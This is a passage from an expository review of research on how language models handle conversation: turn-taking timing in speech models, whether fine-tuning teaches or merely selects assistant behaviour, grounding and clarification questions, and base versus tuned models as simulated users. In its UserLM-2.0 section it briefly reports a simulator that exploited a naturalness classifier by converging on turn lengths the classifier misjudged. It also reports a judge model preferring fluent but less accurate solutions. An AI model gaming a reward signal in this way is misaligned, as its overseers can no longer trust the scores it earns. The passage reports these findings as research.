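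However, Moshi sometimes stayed silent when the user had finished, and it interrupted at moments that were unlikely according to a model trained on human phone calls. When users interrupted Moshi, they took over only 17.4 percent of the time, compared with more than 60 percent in conversations between people. Both systems gave far fewer backchannels than people do.

In a separate test, Arora and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of human phone calls and asked it to predict what would happen next. It was right about changes of turn 62.2 percent of the time, but about backchannels only 48.6 percent and interruptions 49.3 percent, where guessing would score 50. A model fine-tuned on audio of about 2,000 calls scored 78.6, 75.1 and 74.9 percent, though it had the advantage of training on calls from the same collection. Still, GPT-4o beat chance only on changes of turn, the decision for which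 words are most informative.

A larger benchmark, *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, September 2026), shows that newer systems have the same weaknesses. It tested eleven systems on 9,728 excerpts, most of them from recorded conversations. The scoring compares a system's timing with people's and allows for what the speaker wanted. For example, silence may be the best response to a rhetorical question. The table shows three of the systems, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, which did best.

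| System | Pauses | Backchannels | Changes of turn | User interruptions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dGSLM | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Moshi | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| gpt-realtime-2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| A program that never responds | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| People | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

A program that never responds scored higher on pauses than all seven open models in the study. The systems' main problem was answering too quickly. People replied within a second to 78 percent of questions that called for an immediate answer, but to only 12 percent of those that called for thought. Moshi replied that quickly at least 95 percent of the time. It ranked second on an older benchmark that rewards speed, but tenth on this one.

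The systems were also too slow with backchannels. When a speaker invited one, people began 63 percent of their backchannels before the speaker had finished, compared with 14 percent for the best system and less than 6 percent for the rest. When systems did respond to these invitations, they typically talked for 8.4 seconds, while people talked for 1.1.

### Separating the text from the speech

Moshi's results suggest that a large amount of speech training is not always enough to teach good timing. One possible reason is that the synthetic conversations it was trained on began as scripts, which may lack the hesitations and overlaps of real talk. Arora and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on more spoken conversations to improve Moshi's backchannels.

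Another possibility is that Moshi has learned more about timing than it uses. Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, connected two copies of Moshi and generated 2,880 100-second conversations. They then trained probes on one copy's internal states. The probes could predict better than chance when a stretch of either copy's speech would end and whether the speaker would continue, using states from up to almost two seconds earlier.

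This evidence is weaker than it sounds because every conversation began with the same scenario, a request for a medical appointment. Riera and colleagues suspect that the probes partly learned the typical rhythm of these calls. Moshi may also predict another copy of itself much more easily than it predicts a person.

If the information is there, developers might be able to use it without retraining. Arora and colleagues suggest making Moshi more likely to start speaking when the user pauses and to fall silent when the user interrupts. Riera and colleagues tried a cruder method, making padding less likely throughout the conversation. The models spoke sooner, but their internal states became less closely aligned with each other, so this method is a poor substitute for choosing the right moment to speak.

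Comparing Moshi with dGSLM, an earlier full-duplex model trained on recordings without text, gives the best available clue to what the text backbone contributes. In Shamsaie and Modarressi's benchmark, dGSLM roughly matched Moshi on pauses and backchannels but was well behind on changes of turn. We would expect this if text helps a model recognise when someone has finished a thought but helps little with silence and listening noises. However, the two systems differ in many other ways, so a proper test would train Moshi's design twice on the same speech, once starting from Helium and once from random weights.

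## Whether fine-tuning teaches conversation or selects it

Moshi had to learn timing from recordings because ordinary text doesn't contain it. A text chatbot starts with an advantage, because its pretraining data already includes people answering one another. Fine-tuning may teach it something new about conversation. Or the model may already be able to write helpful answers to a user, among many other kinds of text, and fine-tuning may only select them as the default.

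### A thousand examples and thirty dialogues

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) put forward the best-known version of the selection idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model learns its abilities and knowledge "almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, their word for post-training, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training.

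To test this, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model, LLaMA, on 1,000 pairs of requests and answers, with no preference training. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit community for short fiction. They wrote another 200 themselves and adapted 50 from a collection of language tasks. The requests varied widely, but nearly all the answers had the tone of a helpful assistant.

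Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had gone through preference training, in 65 percent of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

All 1,000 of LIMA's fine-tuning examples were single exchanges. In ten live conversations with Zhou and colleagues, LIMA referred back to earlier turns, but in six of the ten it failed to follow a request within three exchanges. The researchers then added 30 dialogues, ten they wrote and 20 they edited from Stack Exchange comments, and fine-tuned the base model again. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2 to 76.1 percent, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

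In one conversation, the first version said it would use a time machine to watch the Apollo 11 landing. When the user asked for a fictional essay about the trip, it mostly repeated its previous answer. The version trained with dialogues chose ancient Egypt and wrote a story about meeting a pharaoh's adviser. It then suggested a title about ancient astronauts, although the story had no astronauts in it.

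The drop in failures is too large to dismiss, even though the test covered only ten conversations and the researchers graded the replies themselves. Thirty dialogues are probably too few to teach a model from scratch what a follow-up question is. More plausibly, the model learned from them that the assistant's job continues after the first answer.

### Comparing tuned and base models token by token

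In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) examined the effect of tuning token by token. They had a tuned model answer a request, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the tuned model's answer so far, and recorded how highly the base model ranked the tuned model's next token. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

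Suppose a user asks how to boil an egg, and the tuned model's answer begins with these ten tokens. The ranks are invented.

| Token | Sure | ! | Boil | it | for | eight | minutes | and | cool | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank under the base model | 60 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At six of the ten positions, the tuned model's top token is also the base model's top token (unshifted). At three, it is the base model's second or third choice (marginal), and at one it falls outside the base model's top three (shifted).

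Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version on 1,000 real requests. The base model ranked the chat model's token first 77.7 percent of the time and in its top three 92.2 percent of the time. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Hello", "However" and "sorry", and they were more common near the start of an answer. The base model mostly ranked first the same words that carried the facts in the chat model's answers. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant and that the knowledge comes from the base model.

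Lin and colleagues also found that tuned models often produce tokens that invite another question. People manage conversations partly by greeting each other, acknowledging requests and inviting the next turn, so some of the changes described as "style" were conversational.

The agreement figures also make the base model look more capable than it is, because the tuned model wrote all the text before each position. After "Sure! Boil it for eight", almost any model of English will predict "minutes", but a base model that ranks "Sure" sixtieth would probably never have started that sentence. If the two models had an independent 77.7 percent chance of agreeing at each position, they would agree on ten tokens in a row only 8 percent of the time.

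A few differences can also matter a great deal. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, compare this to chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95 percent of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very complicated.

### Three examples in a prompt

If tuning changes so little, a prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues wrote a 1,011-token prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example exchanges. Each example answer has the features that tuning seemed to add, such as a friendly opening and a closing summary.

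GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With the URIAL prompt, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, compared with 4.44 for its official instruction-tuned version. Llama 2 70B also did slightly better with the prompt than after preference training, but Llama 2 7B did slightly worse.

Lin and colleagues said that URIAL could also handle multi-turn conversations, but supported this only with a case study. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested URIAL on MT-Bench, in which each question has a follow-up. GPT-4 scored each answer out of 10.

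| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

The first two rows support Lin and colleagues on first answers. The newer models did worse with the prompt than after tuning, and the gap was very large on follow-up questions. The base version of GPT-4 scored almost three points lower on its second answer than on its first, while the tuned version's score did not drop.

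The prompt caused part of the base model's difficulty in sustaining a conversation, since all three of its examples end after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues added more examples of this kind, follow-up scores fell further, even below those of the base model with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same single exchanges raised follow-up scores. It seems that the prompted model copied the examples' single-exchange format, while the fine-tuned model learned a way of answering that carried over to later turns.

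Including two-turn examples in the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to as much as 6.71, compared with 7.73 for the tuned version. For a later version of Mistral 7B, the examples raised the score from 5.55 to 6.31, compared with 7.21 for the tuned version. The better prompt closed roughly half of the gap. The rest could reflect skills that post-training taught, or a prompt that still wasn't good enough.

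Some of URIAL's success also came from how the software picked tokens. When it always took the most probable token and penalised repetition, the later Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. These settings had much less effect on the tuned model. So one thing tuning adds is the ability to answer well even when the software sometimes picks less probable tokens.

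### Training on answers without questions

Hewitt and colleagues found the most striking evidence for selection. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the answers from LIMA's dataset, with every request replaced by an empty string. This training left out the link between requests and answers, which instruction tuning seems designed to teach.

The resulting model still followed instructions. With another language model as judge, it won 43.3 percent of comparisons against a version trained on both requests and answers, where 50 percent would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won only 2.4 percent. The result was almost the same with another base model, OLMo 7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in pretraining. This makes it less likely that the skill came from such data.

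An invented example shows how this could work. A user asks for a tiramisu recipe. The base model gives a suitable recipe a probability of one in a million and a biography of a poet one in a billion. It gives a second request, for a cake recipe, one in a thousand, so it is far more likely to continue with that than with an answer. Suppose that training on answers makes every answer-like text, including the biography, 100,000 times as likely relative to everything else. The tiramisu recipe becomes 100 times as likely as the second request and remains 1,000 times as likely as the biography. Training has made answers in general more likely, and the suitable one comes out ahead of the biography because the base model already gave it a higher probability.

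Hewitt and colleagues checked whether base models can match answers to requests. Before instruction tuning, Llama 2 assigned a higher probability to a request's real answer than to an answer to another request 80.4 percent of the time. After tuning, the figure was 77.4 percent, so tuning had not improved this ability.

Zhao and colleagues similarly found that prompting base models with three answers, without their questions, worked nearly as well as prompting them with complete examples, while prompting with only the questions lowered the scores. Pairing the questions with the wrong answers also lowered the scores, so the right format alone isn't enough for this task.

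Fine-tuning on a single narrow task can be enough to make a model answer general requests. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 separately on tasks such as writing poems from their titles and solving maths problems. On general requests, the poetry model beat the instruction-tuned model 22.9 percent of the time and mostly answered in prose. The maths model won 23.7 percent of the time, though it often ended its answers with the symbols that mark a solution in the maths data. The exception was a model trained on records of chess games, which won only 2.1 percent of the time because it answered almost everything with chess moves.

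Finally, they left the base model's weights alone and adjusted its predictions with three hand-written rules. The rules make an ending more likely as the answer gets longer, penalise repeated tokens, and change the probabilities of 15 particular words by fixed amounts. For a possible next token w after the text x, the combined probability is

p(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the base model gives an ending a 10 percent chance and the rules multiply its odds by 7.4, the chance rises to about 45 percent.

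With all three rules, the base model won 24.4 percent of its comparisons. Without the rule about endings, it won only 10.4 percent, a larger drop than removing either of the other rules caused. Much of the base model's weakness was that it didn't finish its turn, the same problem that made GPT-2 look unfit for dialogue in 2020.

These experiments are good evidence that a base model already connects requests with suitable answers, though a 43 percent win rate against a small, lightly tuned model is a modest result. They used single requests, so they don't show how well a base model would continue to give suitable answers over ten turns.

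### Skills that keep improving with more data

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that the evidence for selection comes mostly from chat, where a change of style can impress a judge. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 or so examples of maths, programming, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Scores rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

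score ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 4, 16 times as many examples would double the score. The gains from more data did not stop early, though the pattern was less regular for instruction following than for the other tasks.

Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors continued to fall. They conclude that the hypothesis may hold for style and format but not for abilities in general. Lin and colleagues had also expected tuning to remain necessary for some tasks, including maths and programming.

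Their most useful experiment shows that a model used as a judge can prefer the less accurate of two models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the maths copy solved 46.5 percent, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's solutions in 84.4 percent of comparisons.

This weakens the case for selection, because the studies that support it rely heavily on such preferences. The problem is less serious for casual conversation, where much of what people want is a pleasant and relevant reply. It is more serious for a homework helper, which could sound like a good tutor and be wrong most of the time.

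### The shortest program that does the job

The two sides partly disagree about what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information a model still needs before it can do a task well:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

Here T is the task, δ is the target score and θ is the model's weights. P is a program that can use the model, and len(P) is its length in bits. C is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. P has to contain everything that adapts the model, such as a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The model and standard software libraries don't count toward len(P).

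By this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis is true if, with a pretrained model, a short program can do many tasks that would otherwise need a very long one.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried many programs and kept the shortest. Some programs contain a prompt, others contain examples and fine-tune the model on them, and others contain a small set of additional weights. The researchers compressed any text in the programs using the model's predictions, so each text takes about as many bits as its total surprisal. At an average of 2 bits per token, LIMA's roughly 750,000 tokens would take less than 200 kilobytes.

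The programs could be very short: one of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, was enough for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model to reach 72.2 percent on school maths problems. This is compatible with the critics' results, because a nearly perfect score might take far more information. A program the size of a small image file took the model to 78.4 percent, and much longer ones barely improved on that. Zhou and colleagues ask how little a model needs to become good, which is a different question from how much it needs before it stops improving, the one Raghavendra and colleagues ask.

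Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared checkpoints of the same model from different stages of training. With random weights, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 never scored above 1.1 percent on the maths problems or 26.6 percent on a test of following instructions, which includes rules that a model can satisfy by chance, such as "do not use commas". After pretraining, the best scores were 67.6 and 68.5 percent, but they required programs of about 0.6 and 3 megabytes. After post-training, making the program longer than about 1 kilobyte hardly affected the scores.

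Pretraining therefore made good performance possible, and post-training made it much easier to get and raised the best scores. The best scores of SmolLM3, a smaller model, rose from 58.4 to 82.8 percent in maths and from 49.6 to 70.5 percent in following instructions. But post-training for both models had included practice material for these two tests, which may account for part of the effect. The short programs also don't include what post-training itself contributed, and Olmo 3's post-training involved about 180 gigabytes of text.

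None of the tasks was a conversation. The method would work for conversations if people or a reliable judge scored whole dialogues. It would then show whether producing ten good turns takes a much longer program than producing one.

### Which parts of conversation look selected

Fine-tuning seems to select, rather than teach, the habits of answering a request instead of adding to it, stopping at the end of the answer and sounding like an assistant. Base models do these things after a little training that barely mentions them, or with a few rules and no training. Matching an answer to its question also seems to come from pretraining. This fits the result that prompted and fine-tuned Gopher tied, since the prompt had already selected these behaviors. But prompting and fine-tuning can select only from what the pretraining text contained. The model talkie, which had seen no forums or chatbots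 in pretraining, still followed instructions poorly after its first round of fine-tuning.

The ability to keep up the quality of answers over several turns is harder to classify as taught or selected. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) placed a question at the end of a conversation on a related topic and had GPT-4.1 compare a model's answer with the same model's answer to the question asked alone. The question made sense by itself, so if the model handled conversation perfectly, its in-conversation answer should win at least half the time. Olmo 3 7B's in-conversation answers won 30.1 percent of comparisons after its usual instruction tuning, which consisted mainly of single exchanges. Adding 10,000 artificial conversations raised this to 42.9 percent.

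The gain was mostly in conversation, as answers to questions asked alone improved only slightly. Scores on tests of knowledge and following instructions fell by about five points. Graf and colleagues largely avoided this drop by adding the conversations during preference training instead. Adding 10,000 conversations at that stage raised the win rate from 35.0 to 40.9 percent, and adding 20,000 from the same mixture raised it to 44.2 percent.

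LIMA needed only 30 dialogues for a large improvement, but Olmo 3 was still short of 50 percent after thousands. The most likely explanation is that a few examples can show a model that a conversation continues, but it needs more training to become equally good at every turn. Some of that training may also undo a habit the model learned from tuning on single exchanges. Graf and colleagues did not test the base model, so their results can't separate these possibilities.

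The evidence that fine-tuning teaches conversation is stronger where the pretraining text lacks the necessary information. Moshi's silences are one example. Another is the assistant's identity as an AI, which Lu and colleagues attribute to post-training.

Selecting a behavior the model already has can still be necessary, even if it takes very little information. Without tuning, Llama 2 ranked right answers above wrong ones but won 2.4 percent of its comparisons. The missing information has to come from a prompt or from training.

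## How assistant training changes the way models predict and produce human talk

If fine-tuning selects one way of talking from the many that a base model has learned, it makes the others less likely. An assistant that answers every request immediately may have lost the ability to recognise when it should check what the user meant, or it may still have that ability and rarely use it. Researchers can test this by trying to restore the behaviour with a prompt or a little training. If that works, post-training probably suppressed the ability without removing it.

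### Questions that assistants leave out

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, counted three kinds of grounding act. A clarification checks the meaning of something the other person said, as when Joel asked Mara whether she meant the neighbour with the dog. A follow-up question asks for more information about something the listener has already understood. An acknowledgement, such as "I see", counts only if the speaker does nothing else in that turn. Putting "O.K." in front of a question helps tell the two kinds of question apart. "O.K., do you mean the one with the dog?" sounds awkward because it accepts the message and then questions it, so it is probably a clarification.

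The study used 300 written conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a charity donation. At each of that person's turns, GPT-3.5 received the real conversation so far and wrote its own version of the turn. GPT-4 then labelled the acts in both the human and the generated turns. The table gives the percentage of turns with each act.

| Act | Supporters | GPT-3.5 as supporter | Teachers | GPT-3.5 as teacher | Persuaders | GPT-3.5 as persuader |
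|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 27.9 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.7 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Clarification | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

Shaikh and colleagues report that the model's turns were, on average, 77.5 percent less likely than human turns to contain a grounding act. But the gap varied widely, and GPT-3.5 asked almost as many follow-up questions as the teachers did.

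A model could match these rates and still ask its questions at the wrong moments. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures how often the model and the person used an act at the same point, after allowing for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a supporter and a model each ask a follow-up question in 30 of 100 turns, and 15 of these are the same turns. They also agree on 55 turns without a question, so they agree 70 percent of the time. Chance would give 58 percent, so κ is (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.29. For follow-up questions in emotional support, GPT-3.5's κ was 0.12. κ between people was only 0.36, so even a perfect imitation of a supporter would fall far short of 1.

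To find the cause, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B in two stages and tested it at ten points in each. More instruction tuning did not clearly change κ. More preference training lowered it for all three acts, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.89. A likely reason is that 18.4 percent of the rejected answers in the preference data contained a question, compared with 13.8 percent of the preferred ones.

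Preference training made the model worse at choosing when to use grounding acts, though it used some of them more often. Follow-up questions fell from 20.0 to 16.0 percent of turns, but acknowledgements rose from 12.1 to 19.1 percent and clarifications from 0.5 to 0.9 percent. Some of the decline in agreement (κ) may be chance, because preference training started from the checkpoint with the highest agreement. However, κ also fell by about 40 percent in a separate group of Llama models after preference training on human feedback. The main comparisons include no untuned base model, so they can't show how much of this skill came from pretraining.

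A prompt partly reversed this loss. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions and to acknowledge feelings, follow-ups rose to 42.3 percent of turns, far more than supporters asked. Agreement with people on follow-ups (κ) also more than doubled, to 0.26, which is more than halfway to the human figure. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that prompting hardly improves agreement with people, but that is true of clarifications, not follow-ups. The model seems to have kept some ability to ask follow-up questions where they fit, even though it now asked too many.

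### Grounding in real chat logs

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, looked at logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6 percent of their turns and the chatbots in 2 percent. The human assistants in MultiWOZ's conversations about hotels and similar bookings also asked in only 2 percent of turns, so the chatbots' low rate may not be a failing.

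Other differences were much larger. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for the human assistants. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18 percent of their turns with chatbots and 3 percent with people. The tasks could explain part of this gap, since a hotel booking leaves less room for misunderstanding than a cover letter.

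The same researchers built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 opening messages in the ChatGPT logs. A model should ask for clarification if the message is too vague, ask a follow-up question if the task needs the user's input, and otherwise answer. Seven assistant models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23 percent accuracy, worse than the 33 percent expected from guessing. They were right 96 percent of the time when no question was needed, but only 2 percent of the time when one was.

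These models could ask questions when told to. The researchers trained a second model to predict from a user's message whether trouble would follow, and used its predictions to decide when to tell the assistant to ask. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54 percent, though that figure is somewhat inflated because a predictor of the same design had selected the test messages. RIFTS also counts a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" as a failure, and many users would rather have the answer than a question, so low scores partly reflect a disagreement about what an assistant should do.

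There is less evidence about newer models. *NC-Bench* (2026) tested the conversational skills of six small open assistants and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored highest on the basic set, at 91 percent, and lowest on the complex set, at 62 percent. The study attributes such differences more to training data and alignment choices than to model size. In November 2026, researchers were still working on how to train models to ask for missing information, the subject of *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026).

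### Base models as simulated users

An assistant's developers often test it on simulated users, usually by telling another assistant model to play the part. Kang and colleagues argue that a base model suits this job better. Let u be the user's next turn, c the conversation so far, and z everything unstated about the speaker, such as their mood, beliefs and goals. Then

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

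The formula describes choosing a speaker who could plausibly have taken part in the conversation so far, then continuing as that speaker. After "hey can u fix this", a hurried user becomes more likely and a formal one less likely, but many speakers remain possible. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely stops the choice of speaker from depending on the conversation, because the model keeps the assistant's personality whatever the conversation suggests.

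The study compared seven base models of 7 to 24 billion parameters with their post-trained versions. The conversations came from Reddit, two collections of chats with AI systems, MultiWOZ, and DialOp, in which two people plan an itinerary. Each model wrote eight versions of the user's next turn, and the post-trained models also received an instruction to simulate the user.

One test compared each model's perplexity on human turns with its perplexity on turns it generated itself. If the model's probabilities match people's behaviour, the two should be about equal. Suppose people answer "How are you?" with "Fine" half the time, and with "Tired" or "Busy" a quarter of the time each. A model with the same probabilities has an average surprisal of 1.5 bits on both its own answers and people's. If a model instead gives "Fine" a probability of 7/8 and the other two answers 1/16 each, its average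 surprisal is 0.67 bits on its own answers and 2.10 bits on people's.

The tuned models showed this second pattern, while the base models came close to equality. But equality alone doesn't prove that a model predicts people well, because a model that gave each of the three answers a probability of one-third would average 1.58 bits on both.

A second test used MAUVE, a score for how closely two collections of text resemble each other. The software represents every turn as a list of numbers and sorts similar turns into groups. Let P be the share of human turns in each group and Q the share of the model's turns. For each λ between 0 and 1, it forms the mixture

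R = λP + (1 − λ)Q

and plots the point

( exp(−k × D_KL(Q ‖ R)), exp(−k × D_KL(P ‖ R)) )

where k is a constant. MAUVE is the area under the resulting curve. The first coordinate falls when the model writes turns that people rarely write, and the second falls when it misses turns that people do write. If people's turns are half questions and half thanks but a model writes only questions, then for λ = 1/2 the two divergences are about 0.42 and 0.21 bits. For identical collections, both are zero and MAUVE is 1.

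The base models had MAUVE scores between 0.95 and 0.97 on Reddit and the two sets of AI chats, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. This is good evidence that base models reproduce the range of things users write. But MAUVE compares whole collections of turns, so it doesn't measure whether each turn fits what came before. Shuffling a model's turns among the conversations would leave its score unchanged.

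### What simulated users do with a turn

Kang and colleagues' test of dialogue acts is more informative about how turns fit together. They labelled each user turn in MultiWOZ with its dialogue act, such as giving information, and compared the models' sequences of acts with people's. The table shows the divergence between the two distributions, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

| Model | Single acts | Pairs of acts | Sequences of three |
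|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B, base | 0.181 | 0.277 | 0.330 |
| Mistral Small 24B, tuned | 0.195 | 0.299 | 0.346 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, base | 0.175 | 0.272 | 0.325 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, tuned | 0.119 | 0.273 | 0.321 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.180 | 0.282 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3 14B, reasoning | 0.184 | 0.354 | 0.389 |
| Tandem (base and tuned together) | 0.088 | 0.219 | 0.280 |

Post-training made a large difference only for the Qwen3 reasoning model. The difference was small for Mistral, and the tuned Qwen2.5 did slightly better than its base version overall. The table therefore only weakly supports the claim that base models are better at choosing what to do with a turn.

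An example from DialOp shows a clearer difference. The user has a private list of wishes for the trip, including outdoor seating, and the other person opens by asking how they are. The human and the base model both say they are well and thank the other person. The tuned model says it is well and immediately asks for places with outdoor seating that are safe during the pandemic. Tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per turn, while people expressed 0.9 and base models 0.9 to 1.2. Some of the excess arises because tuned models copied phrases from the list, which the labelling model could detect more easily.

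The tandem method combines the two kinds of model. A base model writes several candidate turns, a tuned model scores them, and the software keeps the best:

û = argmax s(u, c), with u chosen from u⁽¹⁾, …, u⁽ᴺ⁾

The tuned model can't rewrite anything, so the user's words always come from the base model. This arrangement kept MAUVE and the variety of the turns close to the base model's, and brought the dialogue acts closer to people's than any single model in the table did. The tuned model must have kept some ability to recognise what a user would plausibly do next, even though it wrote less typical turns itself. This is one of the better reasons to think that post-training hides conversational knowledge without removing it.

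Selection can filter out the base model's off-topic turns, but Kang and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Base models have difficulty simulating someone less knowledgeable than the model, such as a pupil with a particular misconception. They make many typical human mistakes, but usually less often than people do. They can also produce harmful text. All five collections were in English, and the study did not test live speech.

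### Training a model to play the user

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained Llama base models on 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to predict the person's turns instead of the assistant's. Each example began with a short summary of what the user wanted, without the details. After the last reply, the model had to produce a special token to end the conversation.

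They compared the result, UserLM-8b, with assistant models prompted to act like users, make occasional typos and reveal their request gradually. All scores below range from 0 to 100.

| Test | Llama 3 8B assistant | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the conversation when the real user did | 3.5 | 1.4 | 63.5 |
| Staying in the user's role | 63.3 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 78.1 | 71.0 | 94.7 |
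| Looking human-written to an AI-text detector | 0.2 | 3.3 | 80.2 |

In the role test, a model plays a user who has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o tried to answer its own question more than half the time, which shows that it still tended to help when prompted to play the user.

Naous and colleagues also repeated the training from instruction-tuned checkpoints. On a separate collection of conversations, the eight-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 27.25 when trained from the tuned checkpoint and below 15 when trained from the base checkpoint. Since both versions had the same further training, this is the strongest evidence that post-training does some lasting damage to a model's ability to predict people.

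Another of their results seems to be evidence against this. Before any user training, the Llama base models had higher perplexity on users' turns than the tuned versions (98.3 against 26.2 for the larger model, without the summary). An unfamiliar prompt format is a likely explanation, because the larger base model also did much worse than the smaller one (37.7). Kang and colleagues wrote their conversations as plain transcripts, which suit a base model better.

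GPT-4o, acting as the assistant, completed 74.6 percent of maths and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, but 57.4 percent when the more realistic UserLM-8b did. Realism accounts for only part of this drop, because UserLM-8b also passed on less of the necessary information and added demands of its own in 43.8 percent of conversations.

The successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses this problem. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, first fine-tuned a model on real users' turns and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

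quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination)

Quality, and with it the whole reward, is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats an earlier turn or starts acting as the assistant. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the model conveys, and termination rewards the model for leaving the conversation only when it has finished. A small classifier trained to distinguish the model's turns from those of real users scores naturalness. The researchers retrained this classifier every 25 steps because the model otherwise settled on a narrow range of turn lengths that the classifier always mistook for real users' turns.

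A valid conversation had to cover at least 80 percent of the goals, end properly, pass the quality check and be classified as natural by at least one of three classifiers. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2 percent were valid, compared with 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator and 80.2 percent for real conversations. The rate was 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an assistant model prompted to play a user, mainly because its turns looked unnatural. UserLM-2.0's conversations were still distinguishable from real ones, however. A classifier trained to recognise its output gave them an average probability of only 9.4 percent of being real, down from 25.3 percent before the reinforcement learning.

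Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 from an instruction-tuned Llama and didn't try a base model, so their results don't show whether a base model would have done better. But whatever ability to imitate users Llama had lost in post-training, the tuned model could still be trained into the best user simulator they tested.

### Predicting what people decide

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* measures how well language models predict a person's next decision, such as accepting an offer, in bargaining, negotiation and other games. Many of the sessions include messages between the players, so the model has to predict how a person will react to what came before. This task is narrower than conversation because the model doesn't have to write the person's reply.

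Across 120 pairs of base and tuned models and 10,050 decisions in multi-round games, the base model's predictions correlated better with people's choices in 213 comparisons and the tuned model's in 22. Tuned models predicted better in the first round of bargaining, by 61 comparisons to 32, but base models predicted better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Tuned models also predicted better in single-round games, by 57 to 14, and in choices between lotteries, by 62 to 28.

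The study's explanation is that preference training favours conduct that people approve of, while players who have just had a bad offer may retaliate. In theory, the best result that preference training can reach, when it includes a penalty for moving away from the original model, is

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

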